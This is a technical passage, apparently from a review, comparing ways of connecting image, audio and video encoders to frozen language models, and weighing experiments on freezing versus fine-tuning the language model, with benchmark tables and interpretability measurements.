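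Wang and colleagues rejected gates like Flamingo's, suggesting that a gate may not reach a good value in a single round of training. Their results support this only weakly. On MME, a set of yes-or-no questions about images, their best gated design scored 1,556.0 and the ungated one 1,581.8, while both scored 72.7 on the English version of MMBench, a multiple-choice test. The wiring mattered more than the gate. A third design, which differed from the better gated one in that each new block fed the next, scored only 1,425.4 on MME.

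IAA might not need gates because its new blocks are copies of trained ones, which already produce sensible output, whereas Flamingo's new layers start with random weights. Wang and colleagues also trained the MLP alone first, then added the new blocks with a learning rate 50 times lower, because a high rate made the loss overflow.

In all of these systems, "frozen" means that the language model's original weights are kept unchanged. With CROME or a plain MLP, the language model also performs its original computation on the soft tokens it receives. Flamingo, MAGMA and IAA change the computation at many depths when a prompt includes an image. Developers can get the original model back by setting Flamingo's gates to zero or removing MAGMA's adapters, and IAA automatically uses the original model for text-only prompts. Eichenberg and colleagues trained MAGMA's image encoder along with its adapters,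 so the encoder was not frozen.

### Q-Formers against linear layers for four kinds of input

Panagopoulou, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *X-InstructBLIP*, connected images, video, audio and 3D point clouds (sets of points on the surface of an object) to the frozen language model Vicuna. Each kind of input had its own encoder and its own connector, and they trained the connectors separately. Freezing makes this possible, since connectors that learned to work with the same unchanged model can later appear together in one prompt. They built the system once with Q-Formers that read the instruction and once with linear layers, and tested both on 16 benchmarks. These are some of the results with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, on datasets kept out of training:

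| Test | Q-Former | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Naming 3D objects (ModelNet40) | 49.4 | 30.2 |
| Naming sounds (ESC50) | 38.2 | 20.3 |
| Describing audio (Clotho) | 29.4 | 25.3 |
| Questions about audio (ClothoAQA) | 21.4 | 26.9 |
| Describing images (NoCaps) | 117.7 | 22.3 |
| Questions about images (GQA) | 48.1 | 41.5 |
| Questions about video (MSVD-QA) | 51.7 | 49.8 |

The Q-Former was better for every kind of input, except on questions about audio. (The paper's ablations give the Q-Former's score on that test as 15.4 rather than 21.4, which widens the gap.) Panagopoulou and colleagues conclude that Q-Formers generalize less well when a task has little training data. The audio connectors had only about 24,000 training questions, which a language model had generated from captions, and this may have taught the Q-Former a small set of stock answers.

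The explanation is plausible, but poor generalization was not the only problem. The Q-Former also scored lower than the linear layer, 41.2 against 53.2, on validation questions of the same kind as those in training. For images, however, the linear layer failed to transfer. It scored 118.1 on COCO captions, which were part of its training, and only 6.2 on Flickr30k captions, which were not. The Q-Former scored 138.2 on COCO and 82.1 on Flickr30k.

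The Q-Former also started with most of its weights from stage one of BLIP-2, while the linear layers started from random weights. When Panagopoulou and colleagues trained an audio Q-Former from random weights, its accuracy at naming sounds was 37.8%, almost the same as before. The initialization therefore doesn't explain its lead on audio. They didn't run the same check for images, where BLIP-2's training should help most.

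The linear layer was also unusual, because it had to be far bigger than a normal linear connector to match the Q-Former's 188 million weights. The paper defines it as mapping one feature vector to all the soft tokens at once. For an image vector of 1,408 numbers and 32 tokens of 4,096 numbers each, this would need about 185 million weights, whereas a matrix applied to each patch would need 5.8 million. If the team built it this way, it resembled the linear map in Frozen, which starts from one summary vector per image, and its poor scores would be weak evidence about linear connectors that keep every patch.

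Combining inputs gave mixed results. Adding the soundtrack to a video raised the Q-Former's caption score on VATEX from 59.2 to 60.9 but lowered the linear version's from 46.2 to 35.5. The team also built a test in which the system must choose which of two inputs, such as a sound and a video, fits a question. The linear version did better with audio and video (47.1% against 34.0%), and the Q-Former did better with images and 3D objects (48.1% against 41.4%). Random guessing would score 50%, so none of these figures is evidence that the systems could compare the inputs.

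### Six connectors on one pair of frozen models

*SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) compared a wider range of designs. Every system used a frozen DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, and a frozen 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. The connectors were trained only on Conceptual Captions, the dataset that Frozen used. Shen and colleagues reimplemented the earlier connectors, so the rows below are not results for the original MiniGPT-4, Honeybee or BLIP-2.

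| Connector | Tokens | Captions (CIDEr) | Captions with a false object (%) | COCO-QA (%) | POPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 576 | 28.6 | 21.6 | 21.3 | 61.7 |
| Two-layer MLP | 576 | 46.9 | 11.3 | 33.5 | 66.8 |
| Pixel-unshuffle and MLP | 144 | 51.1 | 13.8 | 34.1 | 57.2 |
| Convolution and pooling | 144 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 23.9 | 73.9 |
| 32 learned queries | 32 | 26.3 | 33.7 | 17.7 | 59.3 |
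| 64 learned queries | 64 | 19.4 | 31.6 | 17.2 | 62.0 |
| SAVERA | 576 | 56.2 | 9.1 | 36.1 | 82.9 |

CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches several written by people, and gives more weight to informative words. All of these scores are low compared with the 73.0 that the smallest Flamingo scored on COCO captions without any examples of captioned images. Part of the difference may be due to style, since several systems produced long descriptions that began with "The image is a photograph of", while the reference captions are short. Longer captions are also more likely to mention an object that isn't there.

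The MLP did much better than the linear connector with the same data and number of tokens. Eichenberg and colleagues had found no benefit from an MLP in MAGMA, but they also trained the image encoder, which could adapt to a simple connector. Their encoder had also learned from captioned images, so its features may have needed less conversion than DINOv2's.

However, linearity only partly explains the linear connector's low score. Shen and colleagues also tried a rotation, which maps image features to text features while preserving the angles between them, and it scored 35.5 on captions. A rotation is itself a linear map, so a freely trained matrix could have done at least as well. The linear connector's training must have failed to find the best matrix.

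The results for the learned queries fit the earlier evidence that such queries need a lot of training. These were trained on about three million captions, whereas BLIP-2 used 129 million images. Doubling the number of queries made the generated captions worse, which suggests that the number of tokens was not the main limit.

The connectors rank very differently on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in the picture. Pixel-unshuffle, the best of the earlier designs on captions, came last, and its score of 52.6% on the hardest version of the test was close to guessing. The scoring program counts an answer as "no" if its first sentence contains a negation, so a system that ignores the question and describes the picture is presumably counted as answering "yes" every time. None of the connectors had been trained on questions, so POPE may partly measure whether the soft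 tokens leave Vicuna able to answer a question at all. The same difficulty probably affected BLIP-2 without stage one.

SAVERA keeps one token per patch and has two parts. The first converts image features and text into a shared code of 16,384 numbers, most of them near zero, and trains an MLP so that an image and its caption get similar codes. The second adds a correction to the soft tokens, based on the prompt and the original image features. With only the first part, the system scored 50.1 on captions, slightly below pixel-unshuffle, and 75.0% on POPE. Its lead on captions thus comes from the second part, which no other connector in the comparison has.

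Shen and colleagues also trained small classifiers on the features before and after the first part of SAVERA. Accuracy at identifying the spatial relation between objects fell from 76.1% to 65.5%, and the score for recognizing objects fell from 66.6 to 59.8. The system still had one vector per patch, so a connector can make spatial information harder to recover even without reducing the number of tokens.

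### Design, token count and training data

In the SAVERA comparison, pixel-unshuffle and convolution both produce 144 tokens but score 51.1 and 23.0 on captions, so the number of tokens doesn't explain the difference. The effect of token count is easiest to see in the two MLP designs. Pixel-unshuffle, which produces a quarter as many tokens as the other, did slightly better on short captions and on COCO-QA overall, but its accuracy on questions about color was 31.1%, compared with 38.2% for the other design.

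That doesn't carry over to tasks such as reading small text, where the document reader OCRia-1 improved with more tokens. It also doesn't settle how many tokens GQA-style questions need. In MAGMA, accuracy on GQA rose considerably when the number of soft tokens went from 49 to 144, but Eichenberg and colleagues switched to a larger encoder at the same time and say they can't separate the two effects.

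Several of the teams also varied the training data, and this usually changed the results more than the connector did:

| System and test | Change to the connector | Effect | Change to the data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo, overall score | MLP in place of the resampler | −4.1 | no web pages with images among the text | −17.3 |
| CROME, MM-Vet | adapter added | +2.2 | 8 million instruction samples, up from 1.2 million | +14.7 |
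| IAA, MMBench in Chinese | ungated in place of the best gated design | +0.7 | 300,000 more samples, mostly Chinese | +5.0 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the changes to the data were drastic or aimed at the test in question, while the changes to the connector were between reasonable alternatives. A bad connector can also hurt performance. Flamingo's score dropped to 59.8 with a single new layer. Replacing Flamingo's encoder with CLIP's ViT-L/14 lowered the score by 5.8 points, more than replacing the resampler did.

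Adding training data can also make a test less demanding. MAGMA's zero-shot accuracy on VQAv2 was 36.4% without adapters and 60.0% in the final model, but the final model's training data included the training questions from VQAv2 and three of the other benchmarks.

Connector design seems to matter most when training data are limited. With three million captions, the best of the earlier designs in the SAVERA comparison scored more than twice as high on captions as the worst. Flamingo's training data included about two billion captioned images, and its MLP connector scored only 9% below the resampler on image captions. This agrees with the point Yao and colleagues took from the MM1 study. The evidence is indirect, though, because Flamingo and SAVERA also differ in their encoders, their language models and the depth at which the image enters. Neither team also repeated its connector comparison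 with more or less data.

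## Experiments that freeze or unfreeze the language model

Several teams have built the same system twice, once with the language model frozen and once with it unfrozen. In 2021 and 2022, freezing gave better scores. Since 2023, the larger studies of models that generate text have mostly found that training the language model for at least part of the process works better. This reversal is hard to explain because the early and later experiments differ in data, connectors and training stages, but the published results rule out some of the simpler explanations.

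### Early results in favor of freezing

Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained several versions of Frozen on the same three million captions. They tested them on VQAv2 and on OKVQA, which needs outside knowledge. The prompt contained zero, one or four worked examples. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Version | VQAv2, 0 | 1 | 4 | OKVQA, 0 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model frozen | 29.5 | 35.7 | 38.2 | 5.9 | 9.7 | 12.6 |
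| Language model fine-tuned | 24.0 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Frozen, all images black | 26.2 | 33.5 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 0.0 |
| Frozen, smaller language model | – | – | – | 4.0 | 5.9 | 6.6 |

On VQAv2, the fine-tuned version did worse than the blind one at every number of examples tested, so poor vision can't explain its low scores. Fine-tuning on captions must have damaged some language ability, such as answering questions or picking up a task from examples. Four examples raised accuracy by 8.7 points with the frozen model but by only 5.2 with the fine-tuned one. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues point out that the captions contained far less text than the original training data. A version with no pretraining scored 0.0% on VQAv2.

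The OKVQA results give more evidence about knowledge carried over from text. With four examples, the frozen 400-million-parameter language model scored 6.6%, against 12.6% for the frozen 7-billion-parameter model, which learned from the same web text. The captions contained almost no proper names, so the larger model's additional facts about named people and things must have come from text. However, larger models are also better at learning from examples, and the gap without examples was only 1.9 points, so knowledge may not account for the whole difference. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model lowered its four-example score to 4.6%, below that of the smaller frozen model.

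All of these OKVQA scores are very low compared with the 39.4% that a specialized system of the time reached, and the blind version's drop from 7.2% to 0.0% suggests that they are unstable. Much of the difficulty seems to have come from the question format. Adding VQAv2's training questions to Frozen's training raised its zero-shot accuracy on OKVQA from 5.9% to 19.6%. A blind version trained this way reached 12.5%, so practice with questions helped more than access to the images did.

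*Flamingo* includes the same kind of test with much more data. As in its connector tests, the team used the smallest model and put four examples in the prompt:

| Language model | Image captions (COCO) | OKVQA | VQAv2 | Video questions (MSVD-QA) | Video captions (VATEX) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 86.5 | 42.1 | 55.8 | 36.3 | 53.4 | 70.7 |
| Trained from its pretrained weights | 81.2 | 33.7 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 53.9 | 62.7 |
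| Trained from random weights | 74.8 | 31.5 | 45.6 | 26.9 | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| Trained from its pretrained weights, with the original text data mixed in | 83.0 | 42.5 | 53.3 | 35.1 | 51.1 | 68.6 |

Unfreezing the language model lowered scores by 8.4 points on each set of questions about still images but did not lower them on video captions. On OKVQA, the pretrained model scored only 2.2 points higher than one that started from random weights.

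In another test, the Flamingo team kept the language model frozen but used one pretrained on C4, a smaller and less carefully filtered text collection. It scored 34.4 on OKVQA, 47.1 on VQAv2 and 62.8 overall, almost the same as the unfrozen model. Unfreezing therefore lowered performance about as much as starting from a language model with worse training. The team describes the loss as catastrophic forgetting, this time in the usual sense of the term.

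### VILA: frozen for how long?

The study most often cited on the other side is *VILA* (2023), from a team that included NVIDIA researchers. They connected a CLIP encoder to Llama-2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, in three stages. They trained the connector alone on captions, then pre-trained on web pages containing 25 million images, then tuned the system on instructions, mostly questions about images. They varied whether the language model changed in the second and third stages. The scores are averages over two sets of questions (OKVQA and TextVQA) and two sets of captions (COCO and Flickr30k):

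| Pre-training | Instruction tuning | Connector | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozen | frozen | transformer block | 13.4 | 37.5 |
| frozen | trained | transformer block | 66.8 | 57.6 |
| trained | trained | transformer block | 66.8 | 68.8 |
| trained | trained | linear | 68.7 | 70.9 |

The VILA paper concludes that freezing the language model allows "decent zero-shot performance" but that learning from examples in the prompt requires an unfrozen model. However, the system with the good zero-shot score had a language model that was frozen only during pre-training, then trained in the instruction stage. With the language model frozen in both stages, the zero-shot score was 13.4.

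The weakness with examples is also narrower than the averages make it look. In the system frozen only during pre-training, four examples lowered the COCO caption score from 109.4 to 88.0 but raised OKVQA accuracy slightly, from 47.1% to 47.7%. The fully trained system was only 2.1 points better on OKVQA and 2.2 points better on TextVQA. Nearly all of the difference between the two systems comes from captions, which were rare in the instruction data. Freezing during pre-training seems to have left the system worse at tasks unlike those it was later trained on, but not necessarily unable to learn from examples.

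The system that stayed frozen throughout gained the most from examples, with its COCO score rising from 17.4 to 60.2. The base Llama-2 model was not trained to follow instructions, so the examples may have shown it what kind of output to produce. The prompt-tuning experiments with T5 showed that soft tokens are bad at imposing a new output format. InstructBLIP, whose frozen language model had already learned to follow instructions, did reasonably well on zero-shot questions. The 13.4 is therefore poor evidence about frozen models in general, and the VILA team warns against comparing these scores with those in other papers.

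They suggest that training the language model brings image and text vectors closer together in its deeper layers, and that learning from examples depends on this. They measured the similarity of the two kinds of vector at each layer in three systems. Similarity in the deeper layers rose along with the four-example scores, but this is a correlation, and one of the systems also had a different connector.

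The team tried two compromises between freezing and full training. In the first, they froze Llama-2 during pre-training and gave image tokens their own set of trainable weights, called a visual expert. The resulting model was 1.9 times as large but scored lower than one with ordinary fine-tuning, at 67.0 against 71.0 without examples and 64.8 against 72.1 with four. In the second, they used LoRA with rank 64, which reached 69.4% on VQAv2, compared with 79.9% for full fine-tuning. The gap was larger on TextVQA, where LoRA reached 50.0% and full fine-tuning 64.4%.

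*PaliGemma* (2024), which describes a 3-billion-parameter Google model, supports VILA's finding about pre-training. It compares freezing and training each part during multimodal pre-training and reports scores after transfer to individual tasks. Every option with a frozen language model scored significantly worse, while freezing the image encoder made no difference. Resetting any pretrained part to random weights lowered scores far more than freezing did. These scores measure how good a starting point each model is for further training, whereas Frozen's and Flamingo's measured what a model could do without it.

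### The answer depends on the connector

Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues (2024), in *What matters when building vision-language models?*, tested freezing and architecture together while developing Idefics2, an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained each version for 6,000 steps and averaged its scores on VQAv2, TextVQA, OKVQA and COCO, with four examples in the prompt:

| How the image enters | Encoder and language model | Score |
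|---|---|---|
| Soft tokens, no resampler | frozen | 51.8 |
| Soft tokens, with resampler | frozen | 60.3 |
| Cross-attention layers | frozen | 66.7 |
| Cross-attention layers | LoRA | 67.3 |
| Soft tokens, with resampler | LoRA | 69.5 |

With both pretrained networks frozen, cross-attention won by 6.4 points. With LoRA, soft tokens won by 2.2. LoRA added 9.2 points to the soft-token system and only 0.6 to the cross-attention system. (The paper's text puts the larger gain at 12.9 points, which doesn't match its own table.)

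A plausible reason is that a system needs a certain number of trainable weights, regardless of where they are. The cross-attention version had 2 billion, about 1.3 billion more than the soft-token version with a resampler. In the frozen runs, the score rose with the number of trainable weights. Once LoRA made the language model adjustable, the extra layers gave no further advantage. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* gives the same explanation for Flamingo's good results with a frozen language model, since Flamingo's new layers typically add about a quarter of that model's size.

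*Efficient Architectures for High Resolution Vision-Language Models* (2025) supports this result for frozen language models. With the language model frozen, cross-attention clearly beat two designs with a linear connector.

Laurençon and colleagues applied LoRA to Idefics2's image encoder as well as its language model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the language model. They also couldn't measure the effect of full fine-tuning, because the loss diverged when they unfroze all the weights of the soft-token version. Neither a much lower learning rate nor gradual unfreezing fixed this.

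If trainable capacity is what matters, a frozen model with enough new layers should be able to match a trained one. Wang and colleagues found this with IAA, which adds eight trainable blocks to a frozen Llama 3. They compared it with LLaVA-Llama3, which has the same encoder, base model and 1.2 million training examples, but an unfrozen language model. IAA scored higher on MME (1,560.2 against 1,506.0), MMBench (69.9 against 68.9) and MMMU, a test with college-level questions (39.0 against 36.8). Another group trained LLaVA-Llama3, so its training settings may have differed too.

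VILA's visual expert is a similar idea, but it scored several points below fine-tuning. The results may differ because IAA's 1.2 million examples were too few to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model well, while VILA had 25 million images for pre-training alone. This is a guess, since there is only one comparison on each side.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent comparison concerns an embedding model, which turns each input into a single vector for search and generates no text. Kurpath, Kaithakkodan and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Embed-Mini*, attached encoders for other inputs to a frozen embedding model. They trained the system so that the vector for an image or recording would match the frozen model's own vector for a detailed caption of it. They then repeated the training with LoRA on the embedding model, at two sizes:

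| Input | 0.9B, frozen | 0.9B, LoRA | 2.3B, frozen | 2.3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 49.57 | 46.44 | 47.94 | 47.29 |
| Speech | 44.43 | 47.09 | 41.55 | 31.02 |
| Other audio | 33.72 | 34.83 | 33.97 | 25.57 |
| Images | 26.23 | 30.04 | 64.80 | 64.34 |
| Video | 18.80 | 24.46 | 55.18 | 54.60 |
| Documents as images | 46.98 | 51.04 | 58.10 | 58.02 |

In the smaller model, LoRA improved scores on every new kind of input but lowered the text score by 3.13 points. The gains on images and video are much larger than the variation Kurpath and colleagues measured between random seeds (standard deviations of 0.43 and 0.95 points). In the larger model, LoRA lowered every score.

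The two systems differed in more than size, so their results don't show that unfreezing helps small models and hurts large ones. The smaller system started from a text-only model, while the larger one started from a model that could already process images, so only speech and other audio were new to it. With unfreezing, the larger system lost 10.53 points on speech and 8.40 on other audio, while the smaller one gained on both. Kurpath and colleagues suggest that the updates disturbed the match between sounds and captions that earlier training had established. A learning rate that was too high for the larger model could produce the same pattern.

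*EmbeddingGemma 2*, also an embedding model, instead trains its backbone. The team writes that freezing a text-only backbone "empirically seems to limit" its understanding of other inputs, and notes that many of the strongest multimodal embedding models train theirs. The team did not test the effect of freezing on its own model.

They do compare EmbeddingGemma 2 with jina-embeddings-v5-omni-nano, which keeps both its text backbone and its encoders frozen. EmbeddingGemma 2 scored higher on images (57.3 against 31.6) and video (50.7 against 30.7). The frozen system scored higher on documents (71.3 against 67.8) and multilingual text (65.5 against 61.4). The models differ in their data, encoders and training methods, so these gaps are weak evidence about the effect of freezing. The document result does show that a system with a frozen text backbone can do well on at least one kind of image.

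Freezing matters less when the language model has a minor role. *Better Together* (2025) used a 3-billion-parameter language model only to help train an image classifier. On one dataset, accuracy was 84.87% with the language model frozen and 84.23% with it trained. On another, it was 66.72% and 65.80%. *Visual Distortion Detection in UGC Images Using Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports no significant loss on familiar tasks from freezing an entire vision-language model and training only query tokens and task-specific heads. However, that model already understood images, so the researchers didn't have to connect a new kind of input.

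Controlled comparisons of models that generate text seem to be rare from these two years. The final version of IAA appeared in 2025, but it uses Llama 3, a 2024 model. So it is uncertain whether the results from VILA and Idefics2 still hold for the much stronger language models of 2026.

### Why early and later results differ

The amount of image-text data alone can't explain why the results differ. Frozen had only three million captions, so a shortage of data could explain its result. But Flamingo had far more data than VILA. Its test runs made 250,000 updates, each on 1,344 samples from web pages, captioned images and captioned videos, or 336 million samples in total. Unfreezing still lowered Flamingo's score by 8 points, whereas training the language model helped VILA with 25 million images.

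The VILA team found that the type of pre-training data has a large effect when the language model is trained. With about 25 million images in each case, pre-training on short captions gave an average score of 51.1 with no examples in the prompt and 50.3 with four. Pre-training on web pages with images among the text gave 68.7 and 70.9. When the team cut the same pages into separate image-text pairs, the scores dropped to 46.4 and 44.5, so the benefit came from the page structure and not from longer text. Placing two images before their two texts, instead of alternating images and texts, lowered the four-example average by 37.5%.

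This fits the 2021 result quite well. Frozen learned only from captions, and VILA's unfrozen model did badly when it had only captions, scoring below the version that stayed frozen while pre-training on web pages. But the VILA team never pre-trained a frozen model on captions alone, so they didn't test whether freezing would have worked better there. Flamingo fits less well, because its data included 43 million web pages. However, those pages supplied fewer than a fifth of the samples in each update, which may have been too few to protect an unfrozen model.

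Mixing ordinary text into the training has the most direct evidence of any remedy for the losses caused by unfreezing. In Flamingo, it recovered 5.9 of the 8.0 points lost overall, and all of the loss on OKVQA. In the same run, the team also cut the language model's learning rate to a tenth of the rate used for the other parts, so they didn't isolate the effect of the text. The frozen model was still better overall and took about a third as long per training step, after adjusting for the extra hardware the unfrozen one needed.

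Adding a million text-only examples to the instruction stage also helped VILA, raising its average score from 68.7 to 71.0 with no examples in the prompt and from 70.9 to 72.1 with four. This text wasn't necessary for the reversal, though, because VILA's trained model had already beaten the frozen ones without it.

The learning rate affects how well unfreezing works, but probably not enough to overturn the early results. *eP-ALM* (2023) found that unfreezing the pretrained networks did serious damage unless their learning rate was as low as 10⁻⁷, a hundredth of the connectors' rate. At that rate, unfreezing slightly improved results on VQAv2. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues had also lowered the rate for their fine-tuned version, from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, but it still performed worse than the frozen one. An even lower rate might have prevented the damage, but the model would also have learned less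 from the captions. The slight gain in eP-ALM suggests that careful tuning would have brought the two versions closer without putting the fine-tuned version far ahead.

On OKVQA with four examples, training the language model lowered Flamingo's accuracy from 42.1% to 33.7%. On the same test, training it during pre-training as well as instruction tuning raised VILA's accuracy from 47.7% to 49.8%. Harder benchmarks therefore don't explain why training helped one model and hurt the other.

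The experiments differ in the training that comes before the test. Frozen and Flamingo went straight from captions and web pages to the benchmarks, so any damage to question answering showed up in full. VILA was first trained to answer questions. The VILA paper argues that the language model's text abilities were temporarily hidden, not forgotten, since a fairly small amount of instruction data brought them back. If so, an instruction stage could repair most of the harm from unfreezing while preserving what the model learned about images. Frozen's OKVQA score also jumped after training on VQAv2 questions, which suggests that such training has a large effect.

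This explanation looks stronger than the others, but none of these studies tested it directly. A direct test would compare frozen and trained versions of the same system, both before and after instruction tuning. Idefics2 is a partial counterexample, because unfreezing helped in short runs that apparently had no instruction stage. But Idefics2 used LoRA, which changes the language model less than full fine-tuning and so may damage it less.

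The size of the language model may also affect how much it forgets. *PaLM-E* (2023), which describes a Google model for controlling robots, reports that larger unfrozen models forgot much less. The largest has 562 billion parameters. Size might help explain Flamingo's losses, since the tested version was small, but it can't explain why the Frozen and VILA results differ, because both used language models with about 7 billion parameters.

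Of the possible factors, Idefics2 comes closest to isolating trainable capacity. Capacity explains why Flamingo had little to gain from unfreezing its language model, since its new layers were nearly as large as that model. The largest Flamingo reached 82.0% on VQAv2 after training on that task with its language model still frozen, slightly above the previous record of 81.3%. Capacity doesn't explain the result for Frozen, which had a small connector and should have gained much from unfreezing. Its training on three million short captions, with no later training on questions, was probably enough to damage the language model but too little to teach it much about images.

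## Measurements inside the frozen model: what the connector learns

Connectors trained on captions mostly seem to produce soft tokens that match no single word but resemble the vectors a frozen language model computes internally while processing words in context. For an image of a brown dog, the soft tokens would resemble the model's internal vectors for a sentence about a brown dog. Measurements inside frozen models are evidence against word-for-word translation, which would produce soft tokens close to the embeddings of "brown" and "dog". Some of the connectors' effect on the output is steering, in which soft tokens push the model toward certain outputs without resembling any text about the image.

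### A single linear map into GPT-J

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected frozen image encoders to GPT-J, the language model in MAGMA, and trained only one matrix between them. A matrix can rotate, stretch or drop directions in the encoder's features, but can't process them in the more complicated ways a Q-Former can. They reasoned that if GPT-J could describe images through such a simple map, the two networks must organize concepts in similar ways.

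The team trained connectors on Conceptual Captions for three encoders whose earlier training involved different amounts of language. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, NF-ResNet-50 to sort photographs into named classes, and BEIT only to fill in hidden parts of images. To test how much detail reached the language model, the team also had the systems caption 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and counted a caption as right if it contained the animal's name.

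| System | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2, no examples (%) | VQAv2, four examples (%) | Right animal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, linear map | 54.9 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 59 |
| NF-ResNet-50, linear map | 36.2 | 27.6 | 39.2 | 43 |
| BEIT, linear map | 22.3 | 24.9 | 31.7 | 13 |
| NF-ResNet-50 with random weights, linear map | 4.8 | 25.3 | 37.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-J without an image | – | 20.6 | 37.0 | – |
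| MAGMA, retrained | 47.5 | 24.6 | 41.5 | – |

Merullo and colleagues trained the MAGMA in the last row themselves, with the same CLIP encoder. Despite its adapters and trained encoder, it did worse than the single matrix on captions and on questions without examples. With four examples, it was only 1.2 points better. The MAGMA team reported higher accuracies of 32.7% and 43.8%, so the retrained copy may be a bit weak. Even so, the extra trained parts added little, as in the MAGMA team's own adapter tests.

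BEIT's captions usually named the wrong animal, but one similar to the right animal. Merullo and colleagues measured similarity by distance in WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a tree. When captions named the wrong animal, its average similarity to the right one was 0.80 for BEIT, 0.81 for NF-ResNet-50 and 0.80 for CLIP. Any two animals are fairly close in that tree, so 0.80 is less impressive than it looks. But the wrong and right animals also shared 62% of their listed properties, such as stripes or claws, for BEIT, compared with 59% for CLIP.

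The missing detail seems to be due to the encoder. Simple classifiers trained directly on BEIT's features also did poorly on fine categories. Replacing BEIT with a version fine-tuned to classify images raised the caption score from 22.3 to 51.0, with the same frozen GPT-J.

The question-answering scores contain some evidence of steering. Without examples in the prompt, soft tokens from an encoder with random weights raised accuracy from 20.6% to 25.3%, although that encoder had learned nothing about images. They may have nudged GPT-J toward short, picture-related answers. NF-ResNet-50's trained weights added only another 2.3 points. With four examples, BEIT's soft tokens lowered accuracy to 31.7%, well below both the random encoder and GPT-J with no image at all. So soft tokens with some real visual content can be worse than useless for answering questions. (The encoders also produced different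 numbers of soft tokens, 144 for CLIP, 2 for NF-ResNet-50 and 196 for BEIT, which the team didn't control for.)

A working linear map also doesn't prove that the two networks organize concepts alike. A linear classifier can learn arbitrary labels as long as the encoder's features separate the classes. Likewise, a trained matrix could send each kind of animal to whatever direction makes GPT-J produce its name, even if the two networks differed in which animals they represent as similar. The similar errors don't prove it either, because an encoder that gives seals and dolphins similar features would cause such errors with any language model. A stronger test would be to leave some animals out of the training captions and check whether the system can still name them.

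### Separate directions, largely the same weights

Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, examined the vectors inside frozen language models of about 7 billion parameters as the models processed images, video, audio and text. In some experiments they trained a separate connector for each dataset. In others they trained one connector on many image tasks, following the LLaVA-1.5 recipe but keeping the language model frozen.

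Their main measure is the cosine similarity between averages. Let p̄ be the average of the soft tokens' vectors after a given block, and t̄ the average of the vectors for the caption's tokens. Then

sim(P, T) = (p̄ · t̄) / (‖p̄‖ ‖t̄‖)

where ‖p̄‖ is the length of p̄. The result is 1 if the two averages point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

By this measure, texts were quite similar to one another, and so were images. Each kind of input occupied its own narrow range of directions, which Shukor and Cord call a cone. The similarity between soft tokens and text was only about 0.1 to 0.15 in the residual stream. Soft tokens also had much longer vectors than text and changed less from block to block. These differences suggest that the connector had not turned images into ordinary words.

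To find out whether the different inputs used different parts of the model, Shukor and Cord borrowed a pruning method called Wanda. It scores each weight by its own size and by the size of the numbers it multiplies, and removes the lowest-scoring weights. Running it on each dataset gave a set of important weights. The overlap of sets A and B is the number of weights in both divided by the number in either:

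overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap was 0.69 between two sets of image questions (GQA and VQAv2), 0.67 between GQA and an audio captioning set, and 0.65 between GQA and plain text captions.

Two random sets that each contain a fraction p of all weights have an expected overlap of p/(2 − p). Shukor and Cord kept either 70% or 50% of the weights, so the overlap expected by chance is 0.54 or 0.33. The true baseline is higher, because a large weight gets a high score whatever the input is. The measured overlap is above chance, but a value near 0.7 doesn't mean that the model handles two inputs in nearly the same way.

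The overlap between images and audio was almost as high as the overlap between two image tasks. But each of those tasks had its own connector, which may have lowered the overlap between the image tasks. In the LLaVA-style systems, where all image tasks shared a connector, the overlap was about 0.95 between image tasks and 0.6 between images and text, which looks more like partial sharing.

Shukor and Cord also used one dataset to choose which 30% of the weights to prune, then tested the pruned model on another. Captioning lost only about one CIDEr point when they chose the weights using OKVQA, and using other kinds of input also did little damage. The losses were larger when they pruned half of the weights. This test is better evidence than the overlap because it measures the effect on the output, but many of the pruned weights may matter little for any input.

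### LatentLens: comparing soft tokens with words in context

Researchers had mostly used two methods to read the content of a soft token. EmbeddingLens finds the word embeddings nearest to it. LogitLens applies the language model's output matrix to the vector at any layer, which gives the tokens the model would predict from it. Even when LogitLens works as intended, it can miss the content of the vector. In a picture containing the word "couch", it returned "es" and "potato", which are plausible continuations of the word but not what the patch shows.

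Krojer and colleagues argue that a soft token should instead be compared with words in context. Their method, LatentLens, works as follows:

1. They run about three million short descriptions of image regions through the language model and store the vectors of the tokens at eight layers, with at most 20 contexts per vocabulary token and layer.
2. They run an image through the complete system and take the vector at one soft token's position, at any layer.
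3. They find the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity and return the matching words with their phrases.

For a patch showing a church tower, one result was the word "clocks" from the phrase "stone tower with gold clocks".

The team trained nine systems for the test, pairing three frozen language models (OLMo, Llama 3 and Qwen2) with three encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). In each, they trained only a three-layer MLP, on long captions. They also tested six released vision-language models. GPT-5 was given the image with the relevant region outlined and judged whether any of the five words fitted. It rated 68% of soft tokens interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with LogitLens, averaged over all 15 models and all layers. In the nine systems with frozen language models, LatentLens mostly scored between 60 and 85%.

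The judge agreed with human annotators in 84.4% of 1,020 cases. The criterion was lenient, because one fitting word out of five was enough, even if it described a different part of the picture. In one system, 12% of soft tokens passed after only 100 training steps, which gives a rough idea of the chance level. A pass rate of 68% is therefore far above chance, but it doesn't mean 68% of soft tokens precisely describe their patch.

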